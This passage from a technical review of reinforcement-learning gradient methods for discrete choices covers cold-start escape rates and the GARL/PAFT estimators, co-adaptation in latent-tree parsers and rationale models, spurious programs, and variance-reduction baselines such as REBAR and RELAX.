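Razin and colleagues had found the same two rates in a linear classifier, in terms of the reward's standard deviation $\sigma$. Training on expected reward took time of at least order $1/\sigma^2$, and supervised training took at most order $\log(1/\sigma)$. The variance $\sigma^2$ is $p(1-p)$ for a 0/1 reward and $4p(1-p)$ for their −1/1 reward, so for small $p_0$, $1/\sigma^2$ is proportional to $1/p_0$ and $\log(1/\sigma)$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1/p_0)$ plus a constant.

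For graded rewards, the known guarantee is weaker. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that raising the reward by a fixed amount takes time of at least order $v^{-1/3}$, where $v$ is the variance of the reward, averaged over training inputs. Because a small initial gradient could still grow quickly once training began, they also had to show that the higher derivatives are small. A learned reward model can therefore rank every answer correctly and still train a policy slowly, if it gives almost the same score to all the answers the policy is likely to produce. Their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported this.

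The calculation also helps explain why SFT often comes before reinforcement learning. Lin and Ie show that the SFT loss on written reasoning is an upper bound on $-\log P$, and that training on this loss escapes at the logarithmic rate. This works even if the written example is extremely unlikely at first, because a probability of $10^{-50}$ has a negative logarithm of only about 115.

### Less noise, but the same stall

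The reward for each line of reasoning can be the probability $w$ that the model then gives to the labelled answer, rather than the result of sampling an answer and checking it. This makes the policy-gradient estimate much less noisy without changing its average. It is an example of Rao–Blackwellisation, which replaces a random quantity with its conditional average. Because $w$ is never exactly zero, even a group in which every sampled answer would be wrong gives some gradient.

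However, the expected gradient and the growth rate $p^2\|s\|^2$ stay the same. In Lin and Ie's experiments, neither this lower-variance method nor GRPO began learning from a cold start. Reducing noise cuts the number of samples needed to estimate the gradient, but learning is still slow if the gradient itself is tiny.

### Two ways to estimate the amplified gradient

Computing $P$ exactly is intractable because it requires summing over all possible reasoning. Lin and Ie propose two estimators, both of which start by sampling $M$ lines of reasoning and calculating $w$ for each. The average, $\bar w$, is an unbiased estimate of $P$.

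Gradient-Amplified RL (GARL) computes the lower-variance policy gradient described above and divides it by $\bar w^q$. Both are computed from the same samples, so the estimate is biased for any $q$ above 0. The bias is of order $q/(MP^q)$, so it is largest when the answer is very unlikely. At $q=1$, each line of reasoning is weighted by its share of the total $w$. The best of 32 poor attempts can then get nearly all the weight, even if it makes the right answer only slightly more likely.

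Posterior-Attenuated Fine-Tuning (PAFT) resamples from the same $M$ lines of reasoning, with probability proportional to $w$. It then trains the model to imitate the chosen reasoning followed by the labelled answer, and multiplies the gradient by $\bar w^{1-q}$. PAFT's gradient has the same expected value as GARL's but a higher variance. Lin and Ie did not run PAFT from a cold start, because they expected its multiplier to be close to zero there.

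### Financial and multi-step questions

Lin and Ie tested GARL on FinQA, which asks for calculations from financial reports, and on HotPotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. For the cold start, they gave the model each question and its source material with no instructions. With the smallest model, the estimated probability of the labelled answer before training was at most $10^{-8}$ for every question in the first batch.

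The table shows the percentage of test questions for which a single sampled answer was correct. The prompted GRPO runs had the help of instructions and a more lenient reward that depended only on the final answer.

| Model | Method | FinQA | HotPotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, $q\le0.5$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, $q=0.75$ | 30.5 | 53.4 | 27.5 |
| | GARL, $q=1$ | 21.9 | 48.7 | 21.6 |
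| | Prompted GRPO | 30.1 | 53.2 | 28.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, $q=0$ or $0.75$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, $q=0.85$ | 45.0 | 64.8 | 58.7 |
| | GARL, $q=1$ | 38.4 | 61.6 | 57.1 |
| | Prompted GRPO | 46.9 | 63.9 | 57.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | GRPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, $q\le0.25$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GARL, $q=0.5$ | 43.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| | GARL, $q=0.75$ | 45.2 | 65.5 | 50.6 |
| | GARL, $q=1$ | 33.8 | 60.0 | 51.9 |
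| | Prompted GRPO | 19.5 | 64.2 | 43.0 |

The theory predicts this sharp threshold in $q$ for a fixed training budget, because the escape time rises steeply as $q$ falls. The best $q$ was below 1 in most cases, which fits the larger bias at high $q$.

Much of the difficulty was in the answer format. Under GRPO, the model earned a reward only if it produced the exact expected string, including the markers around the answer. The 8-billion-parameter model never did this in training, even with instructions, although about 19% of its FinQA answers were right when graded leniently. GARL has an advantage because it scores the correctly formatted answer directly, so the model doesn't have to generate it. But GARL at $q=0$ has the same advantage and still scored zero, so the amplification was necessary.

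GARL was also unstable. On MuSiQue, Gemma's validation score at $q=0.75$ (using a majority vote over 16 answers) fell from 58.1 to 0.3 within 50 steps. The table uses the best checkpoint from each run, so it does not show this collapse. Three runs stayed stable after restarting from the checkpoint before the collapse.

With instructions in the prompt, the smallest model's GARL runs collapsed on HotPotQA and MuSiQue under most settings. A learning rate five times lower prevented this for two passes through the data, but longer runs on HotPotQA still collapsed. PAFT runs got worse more gradually. On HotPotQA, the model's reasoning became long and repetitive, and by the end it mentioned the correct answer 50 times on average, up from about four. PAFT rewards reasoning that makes the answer likely, and restating the answer is an easy way to do that.

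### The cost of fitting unlikely answers

Amplification applies equally to correct answers and wrong labels if the model assigns them the same low probability. To test the effect of wrong labels, Lin and Ie replaced the answers to 20% of the FinQA training questions with answers to other questions. At $q=1$, accuracy fell from 21.9% to 15.6%. At $q=0.75$, it fell only from 30.5% to 29.6%, still above the $q=1$ result with clean labels. All of these figures except the 30.5% come from single runs.

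Suppose a model sees the same question many times, with the right label 80% of the time and one particular wrong label 20% of the time. Training to convergence at $q=1$ gives the wrong label a probability of 20%, matching the data. This probability falls to about 14% at $q=0.75$ and about 6% at $q=0.5$, and it approaches zero at $q=0$. In the FinQA test, each question had only one label, so there was no correct majority to outweigh an error. A lower $q$ matters there because the model takes longer to fit an unlikely wrong answer.

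This suggests starting with a high $q$ and lowering it later. The standard sequence, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, is an abrupt version of that schedule. Lin and Ie did not test a gradual schedule or compare GARL with the standard sequence. They do note that MaxRL, a related method from Tajwar and colleagues (2026) that also moves between expected reward and log-likelihood, has zero gradient when no sample succeeds.

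### When the escape times apply

The $1/p_0$ result assumes exact gradients, an exact-match reward and a bounded score, which means that a small change in the parameters can change the log-probability of the right answer only by a limited amount. Larger scores make the escape faster. In the four-step program, the squared size of the score starts at 3.6 because four sets of logits can improve at once, and the escape takes about 3,000 units instead of 10,000.

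Lin and Ie also proved that the limit still applies when a model trains on many examples, or in separate small batches, but it then depends on the easiest example. If one question starts with a success probability of 0.1, the theory no longer rules out a quick start, and what the model learns from that question may help with the others. This help is not guaranteed, because examples can also interfere with each other.

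The theory does not directly predict how many updates training takes with Adam, which both groups used in their main experiments. If all the gradients in a batch are small by the same factor, Adam can largely cancel that factor, but it cannot correct the balance between easy and hard examples in the same batch.

### Getting stuck on a mediocre choice

With a 0/1 reward and a single example, exact gradient flow never lowers the success probability, but it can when there are more than two levels of reward. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives an example with three options that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The policy initially gives them probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%.

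The average reward is then about 0.15, so both of the better options have large advantages. But the second-best option is five times as likely as the best, and its logit rises more than four times as fast. The policy moves to the second-best option, and the average reward approaches 0.9. The gradient for the best option's logit is now small, because it is an advantage of only about 0.1 multiplied by a small probability. Any probability left on the worst option keeps the average below 0.9, so the second-best option's logit keeps rising. Even with exact gradients, the policy took over 7,000 updates to leave the second-best option.

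Partial rewards can therefore reduce sampling noise but also create new points where training gets stuck. This may have happened in Mou and colleagues' best run on table questions, which settled on partly correct programs for the harder questions, although sampling noise could also explain that result.

Earlier theory showed that exact gradients do not guarantee fast progress. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that the probability of the best option rises steadily, but only after a time that depends on the starting point. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs a problem with $K$ options in which the policy's reward stays at least 0.9 below the maximum for a number of updates proportional to $K$. This fits the $1/p_0$ rate, since a policy that starts uniform over the options has $p_0=1/K$.

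Mei and Osband propose reducing the weight of options with below-average rewards, especially rare ones, which makes escape much faster in the three-option example. They describe the escape time as logarithmic in the ratio of the dominant option's probability to the best option's, but their bound also contains the factor $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the total probability of all the non-dominant options. The best option's probability cannot exceed $\varepsilon$, and under the conditions of the theorem the whole bound is at least of order $1/p_0$. The method can avoid the much longer delays that a mediocre option causes, but this result does not show that it escapes an ordinary cold start faster. Mei and Osband also found that it can get stuck when different inputs share parameters, although with a neural network on MNIST it still recovered from bad starting points faster than the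 standard method.

Another approach replaces the softmax. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) describes the escort transform, which makes each option's probability proportional to a power of the absolute value of its parameter. With a power of 2, the gradient for a rare option shrinks with the square root of its probability, so the gradient for an option with a probability of 0.0001 has a factor of 0.01, compared with 0.0001 under a softmax. The escort transform is easier to use in a new policy than in a pretrained language model, whose parameters were trained with a softmax.

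## Co-adaptation between the policy and the network it feeds

So far, each choice has had a fixed reward, as with the table questions. If the downstream network is also learning, the reward for a choice depends on how well that network can currently use it. The downstream network learns by backpropagation, usually faster than the policy, and it fits whatever choices the untrained policy makes. Because of this *co-adaptation*, better choices may earn no more than the familiar ones, or even less.

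### A race between two learners

Suppose a parser picks one of two trees for each sentence. The left-branching tree joins the first two words and then adds the others one at a time, and the other tree is the correct one. The downstream network devotes a share $w$ of its capacity to correct trees and the rest to left-branching ones. It answers correctly with probability $w$ when it gets the correct tree, and with probability $0.7(1-w)$ when it gets the left-branching one. If the parser picks the correct tree with probability $p$, the expected reward and its derivatives are

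$$J=pw+0.7(1-p)(1-w),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=1.7w-0.7,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}=1.7p-0.7.$$

The derivative with respect to each quantity is positive only if the other quantity is above about 0.41. Training can therefore end with both at 1, where the system is always right, or with both at 0, where it is right 70% of the time.

Let $p$ start at 0.2 and $w$ at 0.5. Correct trees get an average reward of 0.5 and left-branching trees get 0.35, so the gradient moves the parser towards correct trees. But 80% of the trees are still left-branching, so the downstream network adapts to those and $w$ falls. If $w$ falls below 0.41 before $p$ rises above 0.41, left-branching trees get the higher reward and the gradient moves the parser back towards them.

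If each quantity moves at its learning rate times its derivative, the parser needs a learning rate about 5.8 times that of the downstream network to win this race. If $p$ starts at 0.3, a factor of 1.6 is enough. A softmax slows the parser, multiplying its speed by $p^2(1-p)^2$, which is about 1/39 at $p=0.2$.

This example has no sampling noise, and the gradient need not be small. At $w=0.2$, left-branching trees get a reward of 0.56 and correct trees get 0.2, so the gradient points towards the worse strategy.

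*The Coadaptation Problem When Learning How and What to Compose* (Drozdov and Bowman, 2017) describes this problem in sentence parsers. *Cooperative Learning of Disjoint Syntax and Semantics* (Havrylov, Kruszewski and Joulin, 2019) reports that Drozdov and Bowman found that such parsers tend to produce only left-branching trees, because the parsing strategy is biased at the start and the downstream network learns faster than the parser.

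### Parsers that learn only from the final answer

*Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* (Yogatama et al., 2016) used REINFORCE to train a shift-reduce parser, which reads a sentence from left to right and keeps a stack of vectors. SHIFT puts the next word on the stack, and REDUCE replaces the top two items with a single vector. For "the cat sat down", the sequence SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, SHIFT, REDUCE, SHIFT, REDUCE gives the left-branching tree (((the cat) sat) down). The sequence SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, SHIFT, SHIFT, REDUCE, REDUCE gives ((the cat) (sat down)).

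The policy is a small network whose inputs are the top two stack items and the next word. The downstream network is a Tree-LSTM, which computes the combined vector at each REDUCE, followed by a classifier applied to the last vector. The reward is the log-probability that the classifier gives to the correct label.

This design favours certain trees from the start. If an untrained policy picks SHIFT or REDUCE with equal probability whenever both are possible, it produces the fully left-branching tree for a 20-word sentence with probability $2^{-18}$, about 6,700 times the average over the 1.77 billion possible trees. The fully right-branching tree is equally likely.

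The first results looked promising. Yogatama and colleagues' model reached 86.5% accuracy on film reviews, compared with 85.3% for a model that used conventional parse trees and 84.7% for one that read from left to right. They noted that its learned trees contained some sensible phrases but were left-branching overall.

Choi, Yoo and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, avoided REINFORCE. Their Gumbel Tree-LSTM combines every pair of neighbouring items, scores each result by its dot product with a learned vector, and keeps one of the merged pairs, repeating this until one item is left. Straight-through Gumbel-softmax, a continuous relaxation, supplies an approximate gradient for each choice. On SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the 100-dimensional model reached 82.6% accuracy after 0.6 hours of training. The comparable REINFORCE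 model had reached 80.5% after 72 to 96 hours.

In *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) rebuilt both models to find out what trees they learn. They trained the models on SNLI and MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, and called the REINFORCE model RL-SPINN. The table gives RL-SPINN's test accuracy on MultiNLI and the overlap (F1, from 0 to 100) between its trees and three references: trees from other runs of the same model, left-branching trees, and trees from the conventional Stanford parser.

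| Source of trees | Accuracy | Other runs | Left-branching | Stanford parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-SPINN | 67.3 | 92.7 | 95.0 | 18.8 |
| Gumbel Tree-LSTM | 69.5 | 49.9 | 32.6 | 23.7 |
| Same network as RL-SPINN, trained on parser trees | 66.9 | 71.5 | 19.3 | 70.2 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 32.6 | 27.9 | 27.0 |

RL-SPINN had learned almost nothing except to apply REDUCE whenever possible. Williams and colleagues point out that a single large bias value in the policy is enough to produce this behavior, whatever the input words are. In an early tuning run, one model settled on right-branching trees instead. The researchers also tried other baselines and more exploration, but neither improved accuracy.

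The Gumbel Tree-LSTM's trees, by contrast, varied widely between runs and matched the Stanford parser's no better than random trees did. They were also shallow, and 77% of them joined the first two words of the sentence, whether or not those words belonged together. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees help because each word passes through fewer layers on its way to the classifier.

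These results are weak evidence of co-adaptation, because good trees hardly improve accuracy on this task. Random trees gave 68.0% accuracy, and an LSTM that reads the words in order reached 69.1%. A parser that converges to a trivial strategy may therefore lose very little accuracy.

### ListOps: a task that requires the right tree

Nangia and Bowman (2018) designed *ListOps*, a task for which the tree matters. Each example is a nested list of operations on single digits, such as `[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]`, and the model has to predict the result, here 9. The operations are maximum, minimum, median and the last digit of the sum, and the model has to learn their meanings from the examples.

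A Tree-LSTM that received the correct trees reached 98.7% accuracy, while an ordinary LSTM of the same size reached at most 74.4% across its runs. Both latent-tree models did worse than the LSTM, with RL-SPINN averaging 60.7% and the Gumbel Tree-LSTM 57.6% over four runs. Trees from different runs of the same model agreed with each other about as little as random trees do.

Nangia and Bowman suggest that the parsers kept changing strategy, so the rest of the model could never fit one properly. Co-adaptation would instead make each run settle early on a different poor strategy. Low agreement between runs is consistent with both explanations. Telling them apart would require comparing trees from different stages of the same run.

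### Matching the two learning speeds

Havrylov and colleagues treated the problem as a difference in how fast the parser and the downstream network learn. They kept the bottom-up parser of the Gumbel Tree-LSTM, which has less initial bias than a shift-reduce parser, but trained it with REINFORCE and gave it separate parameters from the downstream network. In the original model, the same Tree-LSTM scores the possible merges and builds the sentence vector, so every update that changes how it does one also changes how it does the other.

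They then made two changes to REINFORCE. The first was a self-critical baseline, which is the reward for the tree that the parser builds by taking its most probable merge at every step. Unlike a moving average of past rewards, this baseline adjusts to the input. A moving average makes nearly every tree for a long, difficult expression look bad, even if parts of the tree are right.

The second change was PPO, which reuses a batch of sampled trees for several updates. For each tree, it tracks the ratio of the tree's current probability to its probability when sampled. Once this ratio leaves a set range, PPO removes the incentive to move it further. Havrylov and colleagues made 15 parser updates per batch this way so that the parser could keep up with the downstream network.

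The table shows mean test accuracy on ListOps and its standard deviation, with the worst and best runs in brackets.

| Baseline | Without PPO | With PPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 ± 3.2 (61.7–70.1) | 66.5 ± 5.9 (61.4–76.6) |
| Moving average | 65.5 ± 4.7 (61.7–74.3) | 67.5 ± 14.3 (59.4–96.0) |
| Self-critical | 64.0 ± 0.1 (63.7–64.1) | 99.2 ± 0.5 (98.2–99.6) |

Neither change was enough alone. The self-critical baseline without PPO did slightly worse than plain REINFORCE. PPO with a moving-average baseline succeeded in one run out of five, and the other four averaged about 60%. With PPO and the self-critical baseline together, all five runs succeeded. The training examples had at most 130 tokens, but accuracy fell only slightly on expressions of up to 1,000, which shows that the parser had learned a general rule.

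This pattern fits a race between the parser and the downstream network. A less noisy gradient doesn't help much if the parser follows it too slowly, and extra updates with a noisy gradient can move the parser quickly in the wrong direction. But Havrylov and colleagues did not measure how fast each one learns. PPO also both adds updates and limits their size, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects. A more direct test would slow the downstream network's training and leave the parser's unchanged.

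Other settings affected accuracy nearly as much. When the parser and the downstream network shared parameters, accuracy fell to 64.7%. Replacing the Adadelta optimiser with Adam lowered the average to 73.0%, although the best run still reached 99.0%.

The gap between 99.2% and the published 57.6% for the Gumbel Tree-LSTM does not show that REINFORCE beats relaxation, because the two models also differed in other ways. The published model shared parameters, used Adam and had a two-layer classifier, while the new one had separate parameters, Adadelta, a linear classifier and an entropy bonus. Even plain REINFORCE reached 66.2% in the new setup. Havrylov and colleagues suspected that the biased gradient of Gumbel-softmax caused the lower score, but a fair test would use Gumbel-softmax in the new model with everything else unchanged.

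The method did not produce meaningful trees for ordinary language. On MultiNLI, it reached 70.7% accuracy, but two of four models collapsed to left-branching trees. The best settings found in the hyperparameter search had no entropy bonus and only one PPO update per batch, which removed most of the protection against co-adaptation. On the language tasks, the trees generally did not strongly favor any grammar and were close to balanced.

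### Rationales that lock in

Co-adaptation also affects models that select a *rationale*, a small part of a text that is meant to justify a prediction. One network, the generator, selects which words to keep, and another, the predictor, predicts the label from those words alone. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe a problem they call *interlocking*, in which the predictor overfits to the words that the generator selects, and this reinforces the selection even if other words would be better.

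Suppose the label is a hotel's rating for cleanliness, and the generator happens to select comments about breakfast. Good hotels tend to do well on both, so the predictor learns to use these comments. If the generator then selects the word "spotless", the predictor has had little training on it and may predict the rating less accurately. When that happens, the generator returns to selecting comments about breakfast.

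Training the predictor faster does not solve this. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is linear in the probabilities of the possible selections. If the predictor always adapts fully to the generator, the loss is the minimum of these linear functions, so it is concave. In the parsing example, a downstream network that adapts instantly gives an expected reward of $\max(p,\,0.7(1-p))$. This function is V-shaped with its minimum at $p=0.41$, so a parser that starts below that point moves steadily towards the worse strategy.

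Yu and colleagues tried to overcome this concavity by adding a second predictor. The generator produces the usual hard selection and also a soft selection, which gives words different weights. Each selection goes to its own predictor, and the generator is also trained to keep the two predictors' outputs close. The soft selection makes the loss closer to convex, and its predictor can still learn from words that the hard selection leaves out. In tests on two synthetic and two real datasets, the method greatly reduced interlocking and found rationales closer to human judgements.

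*FR: Folded Rationalization with a Unified Encoder*, a later paper, has the generator and predictor share the network that reads the text. This gives the predictor information that the generator would otherwise block, and it improved the overlap with human rationales (F1) by up to 10.3% over earlier methods. On ListOps, by contrast, sharing parameters ruined the parser. Sharing may help with rationales because the predictor otherwise lacks information about the unselected words, and it may have hurt on ListOps because it exposed the parser to the downstream network's stronger gradients.

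### Right answers from wrong programs

A policy can also lock in bad choices when nothing downstream is learning. In *From Language to Programs*, Guu, Pasupat and colleagues (2017) trained a model to turn instructions into programs, using only the final state of a small simulated world as the label. In one example, a man in a yellow hat steps to the left of a woman dressed in blue. The correct program finds the man by his hat and the woman by her shirt. A spurious program moves whoever has a red shirt to position 1, which happens to give the same result. Guu and colleagues found an average of at least 1,600 programs per example that led to the right final state, almost all of them spurious.

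Spurious programs are often shorter than the correct one, so an untrained policy samples them more often. Each success makes the policy more likely to sample the same program again, and it may never sample the correct one.

Perfect exploration would not fix this, because the gradient weights each successful program by its current probability. If a spurious program is 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99% of the weight. Suppose a policy has three logits, one each for the correct program (probability 0.001), a spurious program (0.1), and all failing programs (0.899). If training follows the exact gradient until the success rate reaches 99%, the correct program's probability falls to 0.00034, even though it always earns the full reward. By then, the average reward is almost 1, so the correct program's advantage is close to zero.

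Training also reinforces every step of a spurious program, including the wrong link between "yellow hat" and a red shirt. Other examples can counteract this because, as Guu and colleagues note, the correct reading of "yellow hat" works in every example that mentions one, whereas the spurious readings are inconsistent and may cancel out. But some shortcuts are consistent. A model trained with ordinary beam search, which keeps the most probable partial programs at each step, learned to refer to people only by their position in the row. For one training example, it gave 89% of its probability to a single spurious program.

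Guu and colleagues added random choices to the beam search so that it would find less likely programs, and they changed the weights of the successful programs. The table compares three weightings, all with the same randomised search, by the percentage of test examples in which the model reached the right final state after five instructions. ALCHEMY, TANGRAMS and SCENE are simulated worlds, and the people with hats and shirts are in SCENE.

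| Weight of each successful program | ALCHEMY | TANGRAMS | SCENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its probability (expected reward) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Its share of all successes (log-likelihood) | 48.3 | 34.3 | 33.5 |
| Equal for all successes | 46.3 | 23.5 | 42.4 |

Log-likelihood made the largest difference because it amplifies the gradient for examples on which success is rare. It does not change the balance between correct and spurious programs within an example. Equal weights change that balance. They helped in SCENE, where programs can refer to a person in several ways, but hurt in TANGRAMS, where programs can refer to objects only by position.

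Equal weights are most useful early in training, when the policy's probabilities are a poor guide to which program is right. Later, equal weights discard what the policy has learned, so Guu and colleagues suggest moving gradually back to the log-likelihood weights.

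## Baselines, control variates and trust regions

Reweighting the successes, as Guu and colleagues did, changes the training objective. Other methods keep the expected reward of the discrete choice as the objective, but estimate its gradient with less noise or limit the damage that one noisy estimate can do.

### How much noise a baseline removes

The gradient of the log-probability averages to zero, so a baseline that does not depend on the sampled choice leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The baseline can still depend on the input, past rewards, or other samples for the same input.

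Suppose a policy picks A or B with equal probability, and the loss is 101 for A and 100 for B, so the rewards are −101 and −100. Sampling A gives a gradient estimate of $-101\times0.5=-50.5$ for A's logit, and sampling B gives $-100\times(-0.5)=+50$. The average, −0.25, is the true gradient, but the standard deviation is 50.25, which is 201 times the gradient's magnitude.

Subtracting a baseline of 100.5 from the loss changes the rewards to −0.5 and +0.5. Both estimates become −0.25, so the noise is gone. But the baseline has to be accurate. An error of $d$ leaves a standard deviation of $d/2$, so a baseline that is off by 1 leaves twice as much noise as signal.

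The average reward is the best baseline here only because the choice is fair. If the policy picks A 90% of the time, the average loss is 100.9, but the baseline that removes all the noise is 100.1. In general, the lowest-variance baseline weights each reward by the squared size of its log-probability gradient:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2R\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}.$$

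Rare choices have large gradients, so their rewards get more weight. Practitioners rarely use this formula and instead subtract an estimate of the average reward, as Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*. In the 90% example, the true gradient is −0.09, and subtracting the average reward leaves the gradient estimate with a standard deviation of 0.24.

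### From moving averages to group means

The simplest baseline is a moving average of recent rewards over all inputs. It takes almost no computation and removes the large constant that most rewards share. But some inputs are harder than others. If one image typically has a loss of 60 and another a loss of 140, a moving average of 100 is off by 40 on both. In the example above, an error of that size would leave 80 times as much noise as signal. The average also lags when the downstream network improves quickly.

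A learned baseline accounts for differences in reward between inputs. A second network reads the input and predicts the reward, and training subtracts this prediction from the actual reward. Mnih and Gregor used one for discrete autoencoders in a method called NVIL. The second network also needs training, so it is least accurate at the start.

The greedy-decoding, or self-critical, baseline is the reward for the policy's most probable choices. It requires one more evaluation per input but no second network, and it helped raise accuracy on ListOps to 99%. However, with a 0/1 reward, the baseline is 0 whenever the greedy choice fails, which is the same as having no baseline.

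Another option is to draw $G$ samples for the same input and use the average reward of the other samples as the baseline for each one:

$$b_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

This leave-one-out baseline is unbiased because the other samples are independent of sample $i$. Tucker and colleagues credit Mnih and Rezende (2016) with a version for a variational bound that uses several samples at once. The baseline greatly reduces the variance even with two samples. In the example with losses of 101 and 100, the two samples are the same half the time, which gives an estimate of 0. Otherwise the estimate is −0.5. The average is still −0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.25, compared with about 36 for two samples without a baseline.

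GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group, which includes the sample's own reward. This breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on the sampled choice, but the effect is harmless:

$$r_i-\bar r=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(r_i-b_i).$$

The expected gradient keeps its direction but is multiplied by a fixed factor, 0.5 for two samples and 0.94 for 16. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for this.

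GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which has a larger effect because the divisor varies between groups. With 0/1 rewards, this division doubles the weights in a group where half the answers succeed and multiplies them by about 4.1 in a group with one success out of 16. Prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore get more weight than they would under plain expected reward.

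### Separate baselines for simultaneous choices

A single baseline cannot remove the noise that many simultaneous choices add to each other's gradients. Suppose a network has 200 binary units, each equally likely to add 0 or 1 to the loss. With the average loss as the baseline, the gradient estimate for one unit has about 14 times as much noise as signal, and all of the noise comes from the other 199 units.

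Wu and colleagues give each choice its own baseline, which can depend on all the other choices. If the choices are independent given the input, this adds no bias, because the usual argument applies with the other choices held fixed. In the example, the baseline for a unit would be the total contribution of the other 199 plus 0.5, which would leave no noise.

The method trains a network to predict the reward from the input and the choices. For each choice, it averages that prediction over the alternatives or evaluates it at the average action. Wu and colleagues report faster learning on simulated robot tasks and on an artificial problem with 2,000 dimensions. The simple version does not apply to the steps of a program, because later steps depend on earlier ones.

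### REBAR: a relaxed copy as a control variate

A more accurate baseline would depend on the sampled choice itself, but its contribution to the gradient would then no longer average to zero. Control variates solve this by adding the average back. To estimate the mean of a noisy quantity $h$, one uses a correlated quantity $g$ with a known mean:

$$\hat h=h-\alpha g+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[g].$$

The estimator $\hat h$ is unbiased for any $\alpha$. With the best $\alpha$, its variance is $1-\rho^2$ times that of $h$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $h$ and $g$. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance, and 0.99 leaves about 2%.

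REBAR, the method that Tucker and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds $g$ from a continuous copy of the choice. For a yes-or-no choice, it works as follows:

1. Add random noise to the policy's logit to get a score $s$. The discrete choice $z$ is 1 if $s$ is positive and 0 otherwise. With noise from the logistic distribution, this gives $z$ exactly the policy's probabilities.
2. Compute a relaxed choice $\sigma_\lambda(s)=1/(1+e^{-s/\lambda})$, which lies between 0 and 1. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how close it is to $z$.
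3. Draw a second score, $\tilde s$, from only those scores that would have produced the same $z$. If $z$ is 1, for instance, $\tilde s$ is a new random positive score.
4. Evaluate the reward at $z$ and at both relaxed choices, and combine the results:

$$\hat g=\big[R(z)-\alpha R(\sigma_\lambda(\tilde s))\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)+\alpha\nabla_\theta R(\sigma_\lambda(s))-\alpha\nabla_\theta R(\sigma_\lambda(\tilde s)).$$

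The first term is REINFORCE with the relaxed reward as a baseline. At a low temperature, the relaxed choice is close to $z$, so the two rewards nearly cancel. The other two terms correct the bias by backpropagating through the relaxed choices.

To see that the correction is exact, write $\bar R(z)$ for the average of $R(\sigma_\lambda(\tilde s))$ given $z$. Drawing $s$ directly is equivalent to drawing $z$ first and then a score consistent with it, so the product rule gives

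$$\nabla_\theta\mathbb{E}\big[R(\sigma_\lambda(s))\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_z\pi_\theta(z)\bar R(z)=\mathbb{E}\big[\bar R(z)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\bar R(z)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the average of REBAR's second term without its factor $\alpha$. The right-hand side is the average of the two parts that REBAR subtracts. They cancel, leaving only the REINFORCE gradient.

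Since this holds at every temperature, training can adjust $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ to minimise the variance without introducing bias. Training on a relaxation alone has to trade bias against variance, because lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the gradient noisier. Tucker and colleagues showed the difference with a binary choice $b$ and the loss $(b-0.45)^2$. The best policy always picks 0, which gives a loss of 0.2025, compared with 0.3025 for picking 1. REBAR and the other unbiased methods found this policy, while training on the relaxation settled on a random mixture of 0 and 1. Lowering the temperature fixed this simple case.

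### RELAX: learning the control variate

REBAR evaluates the reward at values between 0 and 1, which a table interpreter cannot do. Grathwohl, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *Backpropagation through the Void*, removed this requirement. Their method, RELAX, replaces the relaxed reward with a learned function $c$:

$$\hat g=\big[R(z)-c(\tilde s)\big]\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z)+\nabla_\theta c(s)-\nabla_\theta c(\tilde s).$$

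The same argument shows that $\hat g$ is unbiased for any $c$. Its mean therefore doesn't depend on $c$, so minimising the average of $\hat g^2$ also minimises the variance. We can train the parameters of $c$ by gradient descent on $\hat g^2$, using a single sample to estimate the gradient. If the reward is differentiable, $c$ can be the relaxed reward plus a learned adjustment, as in Grathwohl and colleagues' experiments with autoencoders.

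Both groups trained autoencoders with one or two layers of 200 binary units on MNIST and on Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters. The table shows the highest training ELBO (closer to zero is better) for models with linear layers. MuProp, an earlier control variate, uses a linear approximation of the reward around the average choice. The REBAR results come from Grathwohl and colleagues' own implementation.

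| Model | NVIL | MuProp | Relaxation only | REBAR | RELAX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one layer | −112.5 | −111.7 | −111.3 | −111.6 | −111.2 |
| MNIST, two layers | −99.6 | −99.1 | −99.6 | −98.2 | −98.0 |
| Omniglot, one layer | −117.4 | −117.1 | −117.2 | −116.6 | −116.6 |
| Omniglot, two layers | −110.0 | −109.6 | −110.0 | −108.7 | −108.5 |

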